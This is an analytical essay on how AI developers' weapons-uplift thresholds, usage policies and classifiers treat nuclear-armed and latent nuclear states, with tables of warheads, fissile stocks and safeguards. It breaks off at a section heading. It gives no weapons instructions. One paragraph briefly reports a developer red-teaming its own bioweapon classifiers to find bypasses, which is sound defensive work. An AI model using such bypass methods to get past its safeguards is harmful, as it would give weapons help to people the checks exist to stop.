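# How AI weapons-uplift thresholds and access rules treat India, Pakistan, Israel and states able to build nuclear weapons

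## The states that are neither clear allies nor clear adversaries

Companies that build the largest AI models test whether the models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Several have policies that require stronger safeguards once a model could help too much with this. Governments decide which countries may buy the chips that run such models and, more recently, which may use the models themselves. Both kinds of rule rest on assumptions about other states that are easy to apply to an ally such as Britain or an adversary such as Russia.

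India, Pakistan and Israel are harder to classify. All three built nuclear weapons outside the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has been in force since 1970 and which nearly every other country has joined. Iran, Japan and South Korea belong to the treaty and have no nuclear weapons, but each has some of the material, facilities or expertise needed to make them. Relations with the United States don't sort the six neatly either. Japan and South Korea are US treaty allies, American forces have bombed Iran in two campaigns since June 2025, and India, Pakistan and Israel fall somewhere in between.

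### Models, programs and users

Uplift is the extra ability an AI model gives someone to build a weapon, compared with the tools that person would otherwise have. A model that recites a textbook chapter adds nothing for a reader who owns the textbook, but it may greatly help someone who would have spent weeks looking for it. OpenAI concluded that a key risk of GPT-4 was that it could produce public but hard-to-find information and so shorten the time a non-expert spends on research. Yanliang Pan and Daihan Cheng quoted that finding in an April 2025 Arms Control Association article on AI and proliferation. A government laboratory with its own physicists and classified archives starts from a much higher baseline than a non-expert, so the same model may do little for it.

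A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. The developer runs tests, such as expert question sets or trials comparing people who work with the model to people who work without it, and judges whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, the policy may require tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), filters on weapons questions, or a delay in release. Some thresholds concern help to people with little training, and others concern help to governments. The developer can revise both the thresholds and the tests.

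A state program is a government's organised effort to develop, improve or produce weapons. The term covers governments refining warheads they already have as well as those seeking their first, so it includes the United States and France along with Pakistan. Japan has a large civil nuclear industry but no known weapons effort, so it has no nuclear state program in this sense, even if it could start one quickly.

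An access decision is a company's or government's choice about which countries or users may use a model or the chips behind it. A company makes one when it lists the countries where it sells accounts, or when it vets researchers for a less restricted version of a model. A government makes one when it grants or refuses an export licence for AI chips.

Whether a model crosses a weapons-uplift threshold is a separate question from who should be allowed to use it. A company can establish that its model would speed up a weapons program and still not know whether to sell an account to an engineer in Bangalore. A government can also bar a country from buying chips without anyone having measured what the chips would add to that country's weapons work.

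### The 1967 line

Article IX of the NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China, which first tested in 1964. Any other country that joins must do so as a non-nuclear-weapon state and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

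India first exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Its government called the test peaceful, but that makes no difference to India's status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear weapon "or other nuclear explosive device" before 1967. Pakistan tested in 1998. Israel has never acknowledged a nuclear test. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that as early as 1968 US intelligence thought Israel could assemble weapons very quickly. Israel has since kept its status deliberately ambiguous.

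So none of the three can enter the treaty as a nuclear-weapon state, whatever its conduct. An amendment could move the cutoff date, but it would need the approval of a majority of all members, including all five recognised nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. The three could instead join after disarming, as South Africa did in 1991. Suppliers of nuclear technology made an exception to their own rules for India in 2008, but this did not change the treaty.

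### What inspectors may see

Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays out of weapons. NPT members without nuclear weapons must accept comprehensive safeguards, under which they declare all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities and inspectors check that the declaration is correct and complete. Many states have also accepted an additional protocol, which, as the Arms Control Association explains in *The Status of Iran's Nuclear Program*, widens the IAEA's access to information and sites and allows inspections at short notice.

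India, Pakistan and Israel accept item-specific safeguards instead. These cover only the facilities or materials listed in an agreement, often a reactor that a foreign supplier sold on that condition. Inspectors can determine whether fuel is missing from the reactor, but they have no right to ask about a military plutonium plant nearby.

Comprehensive safeguards cover far more highly enriched uranium than item-specific safeguards do. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), has an appendix on plutonium and highly enriched uranium stocks by Friederike Frieß and colleagues at the International Panel on Fissile Materials. The appendix cites IAEA figures for 2024 in "significant quantities", each roughly the material in one first-generation bomb. The agency had 158 significant quantities of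 highly enriched uranium under comprehensive safeguards in states without nuclear weapons, and two under item-specific safeguards in nuclear-armed states. Pakistan's weapons stock of about 5.5 tonnes would come to around 200 significant quantities at weapon grade, all of it outside inspection.

India signed its safeguards agreement in February 2009 but has not opened any of its reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel, to inspectors. Frieß and colleagues estimate that about 11 tonnes of plutonium from India's power reactors, plus or minus six tonnes, remains unsafeguarded. They class it as not directly available for weapons because India intends it as fuel for breeder reactors, which make more fissile material than they burn, but they add that such plutonium could in principle be used in bombs.

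### Latency, hedging and breakout time

Writers on proliferation use "latency" and "hedging" almost interchangeably, but Levite and Dalton try to distinguish them by intention. They define latency as advanced nuclear capability that a state builds up through a peaceful program, or a military program with another purpose, without planning to create a weapons option. In hedging, a state deliberately develops what it would need to build a bomb but chooses to hold back for the time being. The nuclear threshold is the most advanced form of hedging, from which a state could have at least one explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build it.

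One rough classification sorts states by how long they would need to build a nuclear weapon. Latent states are more than two years away, and hedging states are more than six months away. States past the threshold have made the parts of a weapon but not assembled them. India and Pakistan were in this position in the 1990s, hours or days from a usable bomb.

Japan is hard to classify by time alone. Levite and Dalton think it could probably develop nuclear weapons "within a matter of months", which would put it near the threshold. Yet they find little public evidence of active plans for a weapons option, so by intention it is latent. Many South Korean politicians call for "nuclear latency", by which they mean a capability to develop weapons, but Levite and Dalton would have to call that hedging. The phrase "latent nuclear state" is looser than either usage. It covers any state without nuclear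 weapons that has much of the material, facilities and skill needed to make them, whatever it intends.

Breakout time is the most common measure of how close a state is to a nuclear weapon. It is the time a state would need, after deciding to abandon its commitments, to produce enough weapons-usable material for one bomb. The IAEA conservatively sets that amount at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association puts Iran's breakout time at about 12 months under the 2015 nuclear deal. By late 2024, after the United States had left the deal and Iran had broken its limits, Iran could have made enough material for five or six bombs in under two weeks.

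That figure covers only the fissile material. Levite and Dalton list five things a threshold state must work on: fissile material, a warhead design and the engineering to build it, a delivery vehicle, the military organisation to handle the weapons, and a political strategy for holding the option open. Analysts mostly count the material because it is a bottleneck they can observe and measure. This count overstates how close a state is to a bomb if it has plenty of uranium but no warhead design, and understates it if the state has a finished design but little uranium.

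Another approach, which also has a poor record, is to watch for revealing acts, especially a nuclear test or preparations for one. India exploded a device in 1974 but probably did not start producing a stockpile of weapons components until the 1980s or early 1990s. South Africa prepared a test site in the Kalahari before it had produced any highly enriched uranium. American and Soviet pressure stopped it from testing, but it still built a handful of weapons. Brazil dug two test shafts but never used them.

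Experts looking at one program can also disagree in good faith. Foreign assessors usually come from established nuclear powers and judge a newcomer's pace by their own experience, which may be decades old and shaped by a caution the newcomer does not share. Insiders can be wrong for other reasons. Iraqi scientists, for example, appear to have promised Saddam Hussein progress that was not technically feasible. A state that builds its bomb in secret would presumably take longer than one that breaks out openly, but Levite and Dalton think nobody could reliably say how much longer. They conclude that practically any method of assessment is "bound to be subjective". An AI company or a government that wanted to restrict states within a set number of months of a bomb would therefore have to choose a way to estimate that time, and different methods would produce different lists of states.

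Inspections do not settle these disputes, because the IAEA's remit covers fissile material and related activities. No international body has a formal mandate to assess warhead design or delivery vehicles. An AI model supplies knowledge, not fissile material, so any help it gave with warhead design would fall outside inspection. Pan and Cheng, writing for the Arms Control Association, add that the IAEA has no mandate to monitor AI models that non-state groups may have access to, even where those models could serve as proliferation tools.

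### Six states compared

The warhead estimates below are Kristensen and Korda's for January 2026. The material estimates come mainly from the appendix to their chapter and are for the beginning of 2025, except that the figures for Japan are newer and the Iranian figure is for June 2025. North Korea is a clear adversary by each of the usual tests, because it announced its withdrawal from the NPT, has tested six devices and assembled around 60 warheads, and has no security tie to the United States.

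| State | NPT status | Safeguards | Warheads | Weapons-usable material | Security ties to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Never joined | Item-specific | 190 | 0.73 t of plutonium for weapons; about 11 t of unsafeguarded reactor plutonium; about 6 t of enriched uranium, probably for naval fuel | "Major Defense Partner" since 2016; no defence treaty |
| Pakistan | Never joined | Item-specific | 170 | 5.5 t of highly enriched uranium; 0.62 t of plutonium | "Major non-NATO ally" since 2004; no defence treaty |
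| Israel | Never joined | Item-specific | 90 | 0.87 t of plutonium; perhaps 0.3 t of highly enriched uranium | "Major non-NATO ally" since 1987; no defence treaty |
| Iran | Member without nuclear weapons | Comprehensive; no access to the bombed sites since June 2025 | None | About 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before the strikes; present state unverified | None; US strikes in 2025 and 2026 |
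| Japan | Member without nuclear weapons | Comprehensive | None | 44.4 t of plutonium, 9.9 t of it in Japan | Mutual defence treaty |
| South Korea | Member without nuclear weapons | Comprehensive | None | No separate entry in the SIPRI tables | Mutual defence treaty |

US law gives major non-NATO allies easier arms sales and defence cooperation, but the status does not commit the United States to fight for them. Pakistan and Israel both have this status, so it does little to show whether a state is a clear ally. Israel's highly enriched uranium, if it has any, may have come illicitly from the United States in or before 1965.

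India, Pakistan and Israel, which are nuclear-armed and outside the NPT, all have active weapons programs. India's stockpile grew slightly in 2025, and both India and Pakistan are working on missiles that carry several warheads. Kristensen and Korda expect Pakistan's arsenal to grow over the next decade, though forecasts vary widely. In 2025 Israel stepped up construction of a new site at Dimona, where it makes its plutonium. The government has not disclosed the site's purpose, but Kristensen and Korda think it could be a replacement reactor. India and Pakistan are also a danger to each other. In May 2025 India used conventional weapons against Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions.

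Japan has by far the largest stock of separated plutonium among the six. At the end of 2025, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), an industry body, Japan had 9.9 tonnes at home, while Britain was storing 21.7 tonnes for it and France 12.8 tonnes. The total of 44.4 tonnes had not changed in a year, although about 1.3 tonnes moved from France to Japan. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expected the same total at the end of March 2026. The overseas plutonium comes from spent fuel that Japan sent to Europe for reprocessing, and JAIF says that in principle plants there will turn it into mixed-oxide fuel for Japanese reactors. By the IAEA's 8 kg yardstick, the plutonium in Japan alone would be enough for more than 1,200 weapons, and Frieß and colleagues point out that plutonium from power reactors works even in a first-generation design.

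Japan's Cabinet Office, in *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), stresses that all of the country's nuclear material and activities are under IAEA safeguards. Japan's plutonium stock may soon grow because the country plans to open its Rokkasho reprocessing plant in 2027, after more than three decades of construction. At full capacity the plant could separate roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, though such plants often run far below capacity. The government is also reviewing its three non-nuclear principles, the long-standing policy against having or making nuclear weapons or allowing them into the country.

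South Korea has no comparable stock. It is among the six because of its industry, its politicians' interest in latency and its plans for nuclear-powered submarines. Other American allies may join it in the gray area. Levite and Dalton mention the Polish president's call for a security strategy "based on nuclear potential" and the Finnish parliament's vote in June 2026 to lift a categorical ban on nuclear weapons. They connect such moves with fear that Washington will withdraw from its security arrangements.

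### Iran since June 2025

Iran is the only one of the six states whose position has changed sharply in the past two years, and outsiders now know less about it than about the other five. Its stock of uranium enriched to 60%, a level with no practical civilian use, rose from 182 kg in November 2024 to about 275 kg in February 2025 and 409 kg in May. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, in Hürriyet Daily News, puts the stock at about 440 kg just before the strikes. That amount contains some 264 kg of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities if Iran could enrich it further without losses.

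On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was failing to comply with its safeguards agreement, because of years of poor cooperation over undeclared material and sites. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning, and on 22 June the United States struck three nuclear facilities. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) describes Iran's other enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged. Nobody from the IAEA has seen the Isfahan plant. In November 2026 the agency told its members that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

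The Iranian news site Tabnak published what it presents as the text of that November report in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, with an account of how inspections broke down. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, replied that a state cannot suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances. He and Iran's foreign minister agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November. In January 2026 the IAEA warned that it could not conclude that Iran's declared material had stayed in peaceful use without information and access.

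A second war began on 28 February 2026. Its opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and later ones hit nuclear sites again. In September the United States, Britain, France and Germany submitted a resolution on Iran's safeguards obligations to the IAEA board. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) lists Japan among the 13 co-sponsors. Hürriyet Daily News reports that the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council that month.

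By November the IAEA had gone almost 18 months without tracking any of Iran's enriched uranium at the sites the 2025 strikes affected. Grossi said on 18 November that Iran had given the agency no information about the state of its declared material and facilities, apart from the Bushehr power station, according to *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* in the Arabic daily Asharq Al-Awsat. He could not confirm that the program was peaceful. In October he had said that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. Lack of access does not prove that Iran has diverted uranium to a weapon, as Tabnak points out, but a lack of visible construction is little evidence about a few hundred kilograms of material that may lie in tunnels. Any breakout time analysts now publish for Iran depends on guesses about how much of the uranium Iran can recover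 and how many working centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) it still has.

Neither side has moved much since. At the board's meeting on 19 November, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's deputy foreign minister had already said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and the United States met Iran's demands. On 29 November the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand entry to facilities under attack while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*). He also said that all of Iran's facilities had been under IAEA supervision, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that no inspector has ever entered the plant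 at Isfahan.

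## One rule for every state weapons program

The simplest approach is a single rule that treats India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, Japan and South Korea like every other state. Under this rule, a developer counts help to any government's weapons program as dangerous, whether the government is Pakistan's or France's. A model that could give such help needs stronger safeguards for every user.

No developer argues for this rule in its safety policy. Readers have to infer it from thresholds that describe a type of team or program and name no country. That omission is weak evidence of what a company thinks. A developer might leave countries out because it sells to many of them, or because it sees a threshold as a measure of the model and decides about customers elsewhere. But the wording determines what a company's testers look for, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed its wording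 three times between March 2025 and May 2026.

### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Anthropic's policy had no threshold that mentioned state programs until version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025 and added one called CBRN-4.

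Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025), a model would reach the CBRN-4 threshold if it could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)", for example through new weapon designs, much faster existing processes, or a dramatic drop in technical barriers. A lower threshold, CBRN-3, concerned people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic assessed it by comparing what such people could do with the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year.

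Each threshold had matching safeguards. Those for CBRN-3 protected against misuse and theft by non-state groups. For CBRN-4, Anthropic expected to need a higher standard, ASL-4. It had not yet written that standard, but it described the security half as protection against theft of model weights by "state-level adversaries". The policy therefore covered states both as weapons programs that a model might help and as adversaries that might steal it. Anthropic did not say which states it meant in either case.

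Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic did name one government, promising to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than its basic safeguards. The promise concerned warnings about dangerous models and gave American weapons scientists no right to use them, so it seems consistent with a single rule for every state, even though the United States has one of the largest nuclear weapons programs in the world.

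Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the thresholds and split the chemical and biological threshold into one for "novel" weapons and one for "non-novel" ones. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal of nuclear risks. They guess that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to lead to a catastrophe on the scale the policy addresses. Another possible reason is that a nuclear program is usually limited by its supply of fissile material, which a model cannot provide. Both guesses are plausible, but they have different implications for the six states. If Anthropic thinks a new nuclear arsenal would not be catastrophic enough, the removal would still be justified however good models get at weapons physics, whereas if it thinks models don't help much, it should put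 nuclear weapons back once they do.

The word "state" also disappeared from the weapons thresholds. In version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for novel weapons covered significant help to "threat actors (for example, moderately resourced expert-backed teams)" that could cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Either a government laboratory or a wealthy cult could be one of these teams. The change log lists no revision of this threshold between versions 3.0 and 3.1.

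Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold again in version 3.3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, on 26 May 2026. Its version history says the change was made "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026), effective 8 July, keeps the revised text. A model now reaches the threshold if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to new chemical and biological weapons, so that "a well-resourced team" could use it to design and deploy a weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

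Footnotes define several of these terms. "Well-resourced" means, for example, a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international universities. The "small number" of specialists might be hundreds. "Otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The weapons are those that could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse, a lower bar than April's "far beyond".

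This is the most precise of Anthropic's weapons thresholds, and it depends even less on nationality than CBRN-4 did. The test is whether a team lacks a specialist the model could replace, regardless of whether a government backs the team. The text names no state, but by this measure a state that already employs such specialists gains less. A developer could in principle write a nuclear threshold in the same form, with warhead designers as the scarce specialists. India and Pakistan have people who have designed warheads, while Japan is not known to.

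The July policy still mentions states in one row, on automated research. The threshold in that row covers AI systems that could do or greatly accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, and weapons development is one of its four example fields. Once a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that the model does not greatly raise the chance of a catastrophe caused by any user, even one backed by "top-tier states". Anthropic does not specify which states are top-tier. China and the United States surely are, India might or might not be, and Pakistan probably isn't.

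On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026), the company based this finding on its expectations for later models and its general rate of progress, not on anything it had seen in its current models. In the system card for its newest model, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had said, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold.

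The November finding has a limited effect on state weapons programs. Anthropic's tests for the row cover only AI research, which it considers easier to assess than other fields, so they did not measure help with warheads. The standard on state-backed users is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to such standards alone. It promises to delay development to meet them if it has a clear lead over its competitors, and to match its competitors' overall safety if all of them can make strong safety arguments.

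The same row contains an exception to equal treatment, based on the commitments actors have accepted. Companies are supposed to design their security against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime, and members of such a regime need not treat one another as threats to their model weights. The chemical and biological threshold for people with basic training has no such exception.

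### Other developers and the European Union

OpenAI tracked all four kinds of CBRN weapon in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. In April 2025 it kept biological and chemical weapons as a tracked category with formal thresholds, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research categories, which have no thresholds. The biological and chemical thresholds describe users by skill. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it meaningfully helps people with basic technical training make known threats, and the higher "Critical" threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The thresholds do not mention state programs, but a state program would fall under the expert clause. In the nuclear research category, OpenAI proposed to tighten safeguards in consultation with the US government, partly because much of the relevant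 information is classified.

Google DeepMind kept nuclear weapons in its thresholds. Under its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the CBRN level when it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. The phrase could cover a small state program, though it fits a terrorist group at least as well. Microsoft's February 2025 Frontier Governance Framework also covers nuclear weapons as part of CBRN and grades models by how much they help an actor who wants to build and use one.

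Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in the same month and limited it to cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. Its biological thresholds extend to help for highly skilled actors, so a focus on amateurs does not explain why Meta left out nuclear weapons. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 includes nuclear weapons among the harms the company wants to prevent, but its numerical limit is on how often a model answers restricted questions, which should be less than one time in 20. Under this limit, an answer to a student counts the same as an answer to a ministry.

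The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the only text here with public authority behind it. Signing it is voluntary, but it is a recognised way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess the risk of CBRN attacks and accidents, including the risk that a model makes it much easier for "malicious actors" to design, acquire or use such weapons. An Indian government laboratory working under Indian law is not obviously a malicious actor, and the code has no list or test for deciding whether it is one. The code does not distinguish India from France, an EU member with nuclear weapons.

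None of these thresholds names a country whose weapons program is covered or exempt. The policies differ much more on whether they include nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the EU code include them, while Anthropic dropped them in 2026, OpenAI demoted them and Meta left them out. For several of the main developers, then, the single rule for every state covers biological and chemical weapons but does little to address nuclear weapons, the one kind that India, Pakistan and Israel are known or believed to hold.

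### Four states under the CBRN-4 wording

Anthropic's CBRN-4 threshold is no longer in force, but it was the clearest attempt to define uplift to a government, and it covered nuclear weapons. A company applying it might have had to decide whether a model that helped India, Pakistan, Israel or Japan crossed it.

| Term in CBRN-4 | India | Pakistan | Israel | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "State programs" | Yes; about 190 warheads | Yes; about 170 warheads | Yes by outside estimates; the government does not confirm it | No known weapons program |
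| "Moderately resourced" | Large nuclear industry; may be above moderate | Limited money, large stock of enriched uranium | Rich state, small arsenal | Rich state with 44.4 t of plutonium, no weapons budget |
| "Relevant expert teams" | Yes; tests in 1974 and 1998 | Yes; tests in 1998 | Presumably | Reactor and reprocessing engineers; no known warhead designers |
| "Substantially uplift" | Depends on how advanced the help is | Depends on how advanced the help is | Outsiders know too little of the baseline | Large if a program began; nothing to uplift now |

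Whether the policy covers Japan depends on how one reads its first term, "state programs". If the term means existing weapons programs, Japan has none for a model to uplift. If it includes any program a state might start, Japan is among the most important cases, since Levite and Dalton think it could probably build a weapon within months. The policy's test starts from an imagined team, which favours the wider reading. A wide enough reading would also include Germany, Canada and the Netherlands.

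"Moderately resourced" is harder still because Anthropic gave no figure and did not say which resource it meant. Pakistan has a much smaller economy than India or Japan but a large stock of highly enriched uranium for weapons. Japan has money and plutonium but no organisation to turn them into bombs. The 2026 policy doesn't help. Under it, a team with "millions of dollars" is well-resourced, which would put every national nuclear program far above moderate, but that figure was meant for biological and chemical work, which can be much cheaper.

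A sensible reader would treat "moderately" as a floor, so a model that substantially helps a moderately resourced program crosses the threshold, and nobody needs to decide whether India's program fits that description. This works unless a model helps only advanced programs. A tool for refining tested warhead designs would be of little use to a beginner but might be valuable to a state with test data and a few hundred experienced physicists. Read literally, CBRN-4 does not cover such a model if India counts as highly resourced.

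The parenthesis about expert teams has a similar problem. It could mean that only programs with such teams count, or it could describe what moderately resourced programs usually have. Japan has specialists in enrichment, reprocessing and reactor physics, who know a lot about handling plutonium but possibly little about making it explode. Whether they are "relevant" depends on which part of the work the model helps with. If the threshold requires relevant experts, it would exclude a state without weapons designers, although a model would probably help such a state most.

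"Substantially uplift" could refer to a proportion or an amount of time. If a model halves the time a state needs to build a weapon, a program six years away saves three years and one six months away saves three months. The proportions are equal, but the second state would now be close to a bomb before its neighbours or the IAEA could do much about it. Or suppose warhead design takes eight months while the state spends a year preparing its plutonium. A model that cuts the design work to two months removes three-quarters of that job but saves no time overall, because the state still has to wait for the plutonium. CBRN-4 has no rule for choosing between these ways of measuring uplift.

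Anthropic defined the threshold more exactly in an appendix, but only for biology. A model would reach CBRN-4 if it let a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate "a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team". The obvious nuclear equivalent would be a model that let a team of new physics PhDs approximate a national weapons laboratory. None of the four states starts with a team that inexperienced. India, Pakistan and Israel passed that level long ago, and Japan's nuclear engineers have experience in adjacent work. Anthropic also kept a confidential list of specific CBRN capabilities that worried it, which it planned to share with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The list may have included nuclear items, so Anthropic's testers may have had more guidance than the public wording.

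The biology test shows why the wording can't distinguish between countries. Its result depends on a hypothetical team with no nationality, so it is the same for India as for Japan.

### The same refusal for every user

Users in Karachi or Osaka encounter the usage policy and the filters rather than the thresholds, and the single rule is more explicit there. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, includes universal standards, "prohibitions that apply to all users and use cases". These cover people who use Claude through a cloud provider or another company's product as well as direct customers. The policy restricts how people use the products and does not exclude any industry or line of business as such. Under this policy, a nuclear power company in India could use Claude for its maintenance records, but an American arms maker could not use it for prohibited weapons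 work.

Anthropic's October announcement, *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), says the new version draws on misuse the company saw over the past year, including in weapons development. The weapons rules now explicitly cover guidance and control software, components that make weapons work, and activities such as arming drones, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. This matters for established nuclear states, which probably need help with guidance and delivery more than with a basic bomb. Anthropic handles nationality separately, through its list of countries where it offers its service.

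Filters apply the rule in practice. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, a smaller model that screens conversations, which it had built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). In early tests it distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones about 96% of the time. It screens by subject, so wherever the user lives, it should let through questions about reactor physics for a course but not questions about building a weapon. The NNSA, which is responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, helped decide what counts as worrying, so one nuclear-armed state helped set the limits for users everywhere else. Its involvement may well make the filter better, since few others know which details matter.

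Anthropic's more recent public work on filters concerns other weapons, mainly chemical and biological ones. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October the company completed a project to find ways around its own classifiers. It compared an automated system's results with those of outside testers who had attacked its biological classifiers between April and September. The goal was to match or exceed everything the testers found, and so perhaps to stay ahead of "even state-sponsored threat actors". The company named no sponsoring states, and a filter that applied only to Russian accounts would not stop a Russian team using a Japanese one.

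Governments can get exceptions to the general rule. Since 2024, Anthropic's policy has let it adjust its restrictions by contract for selected government agencies, for example to allow foreign intelligence analysis. When it introduced this arrangement, it kept its bans on designing weapons and on some other uses. In June 2025 it released versions of Claude for US national security customers that refuse less often when handling classified material. Separately, the safeguards in the July 2026 scaling policy include classifier exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic described the idea in 2024 as a check on a partner's overall trustworthiness and the benefit of its intended use, which a biodefence laboratory might pass.

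OpenAI went further in January 2025, when it agreed to put its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that scientists from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories also use. The three laboratories design and maintain American nuclear warheads. OpenAI said its models would support work on nuclear security, including reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials, and that its own staff with security clearances would review those uses. The agreement shows that a company can give a nuclear-armed government's weapons scientists access that it would hardly offer their counterparts in Pakistan, though it isn't evidence that a model has helped design a warhead.

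The EU's AI Act also exempts systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or uses them.

A model may apply the same rule differently to different countries, even if the rule has no formal exceptions. It learns about countries from its training data and could be more likely to refuse a question from Tehran than the same question from Tokyo. The Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark, which Benjamin Jensen and colleagues published in 2025, gives some reason to check for this. They gave several language models crisis scenarios and changed the countries involved. All the models had some country-specific biases, and they often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The benchmark tested policy advice, so the result doesn't show that models refuse technical questions unevenly. A direct test would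 be to give a model identical nuclear questions, change only the user's stated nationality or employer, and count the refusals.

### Arguments over a single rule

The best argument for a single rule is that a developer usually doesn't know who is asking. An engineer in Bangalore may work for an American chip company, and a government laboratory that wanted help could use a front company or a borrowed account in Singapore. A rule based on nationality requires proof of nationality, and the people a company most wants to stop are the ones most likely to fake it. A rule based on the question avoids this problem because the developer can see what is being asked. The argument is stronger still for stolen weights, because a thief can run the model on its own computers with no account and no usage policy. Security against theft therefore has to protect against every state, including friendly ones.

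A single rule is also harder to politicise. If a company kept a list of acceptable weapons programs, each change of government or outbreak of war would bring pressure to amend it. Pakistan is a major non-NATO ally of the United States and has close military ties with China. A company that had to judge Pakistan's program would also be judging American foreign policy, with no better information than the government has and a commercial interest in the result. A company can more easily tell both India and Pakistan that it helps nobody build weapons.

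This protection covers only the default. A government that wants a model for its own weapons laboratories will ask for an exception, and politics can decide which governments get one. The arrangement with Los Alamos came from such a separate agreement. Defenders of the single rule could reply that exceptions by contract are at least visible and few, and that somebody has to sign each one. That seems right, but it makes the rule a starting point and leaves the difficult decisions about states still to be made.

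Critics can also say that the rule ignores existing arsenals. A model that helps India improve its arsenal is arguably less dangerous than one that helps a state without nuclear weapons build its first. The second would add another government to those that can start a nuclear war, and might prompt its neighbours to follow. The rule counts both as "help to a state program". A defender could reply that improvements matter too. For example, progress on multiple-warhead missiles in India or Pakistan may make the other more afraid of losing its weapons in a first strike. It is also very hard to say in advance which technical answer would improve an existing arsenal and which would be a first step toward building one.

 

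The argument for a single rule is stronger for a general-purpose chatbot than for a contract with a known laboratory. A chatbot's maker has to set one filter for millions of people, while a maker working under contract can ask the laboratory what the work is for.

Some help to a weapons program may be desirable. American newspapers reported in 2007 that the United States had secretly spent tens of millions of dollars after 2001 to help Pakistan secure its warheads against theft. A rule against helping any state weapons program, read literally, would forbid an AI model from contributing to work like that. A developer could exempt security and accident prevention, but explaining how to lock a weapon can reveal something about how it works, so specialists would have to police the exemption.

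The hardest objection concerns lawful government customers. The NPT recognises the United States as a nuclear-weapon state, and American law allows developers to sell software to the laboratories that maintain its warheads. A developer that believes help to every state program is equally dangerous should refuse to sell to these laboratories too. A defender can say that the thresholds set safeguards for products on general sale, and that a classified network with vetted users poses a different risk. That is a fair account of the policies, but accepting it means giving up the claim that all state programs are alike, because the vetted users belong to a state program that the developer has decided is acceptable.

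## Sorting states by alliance

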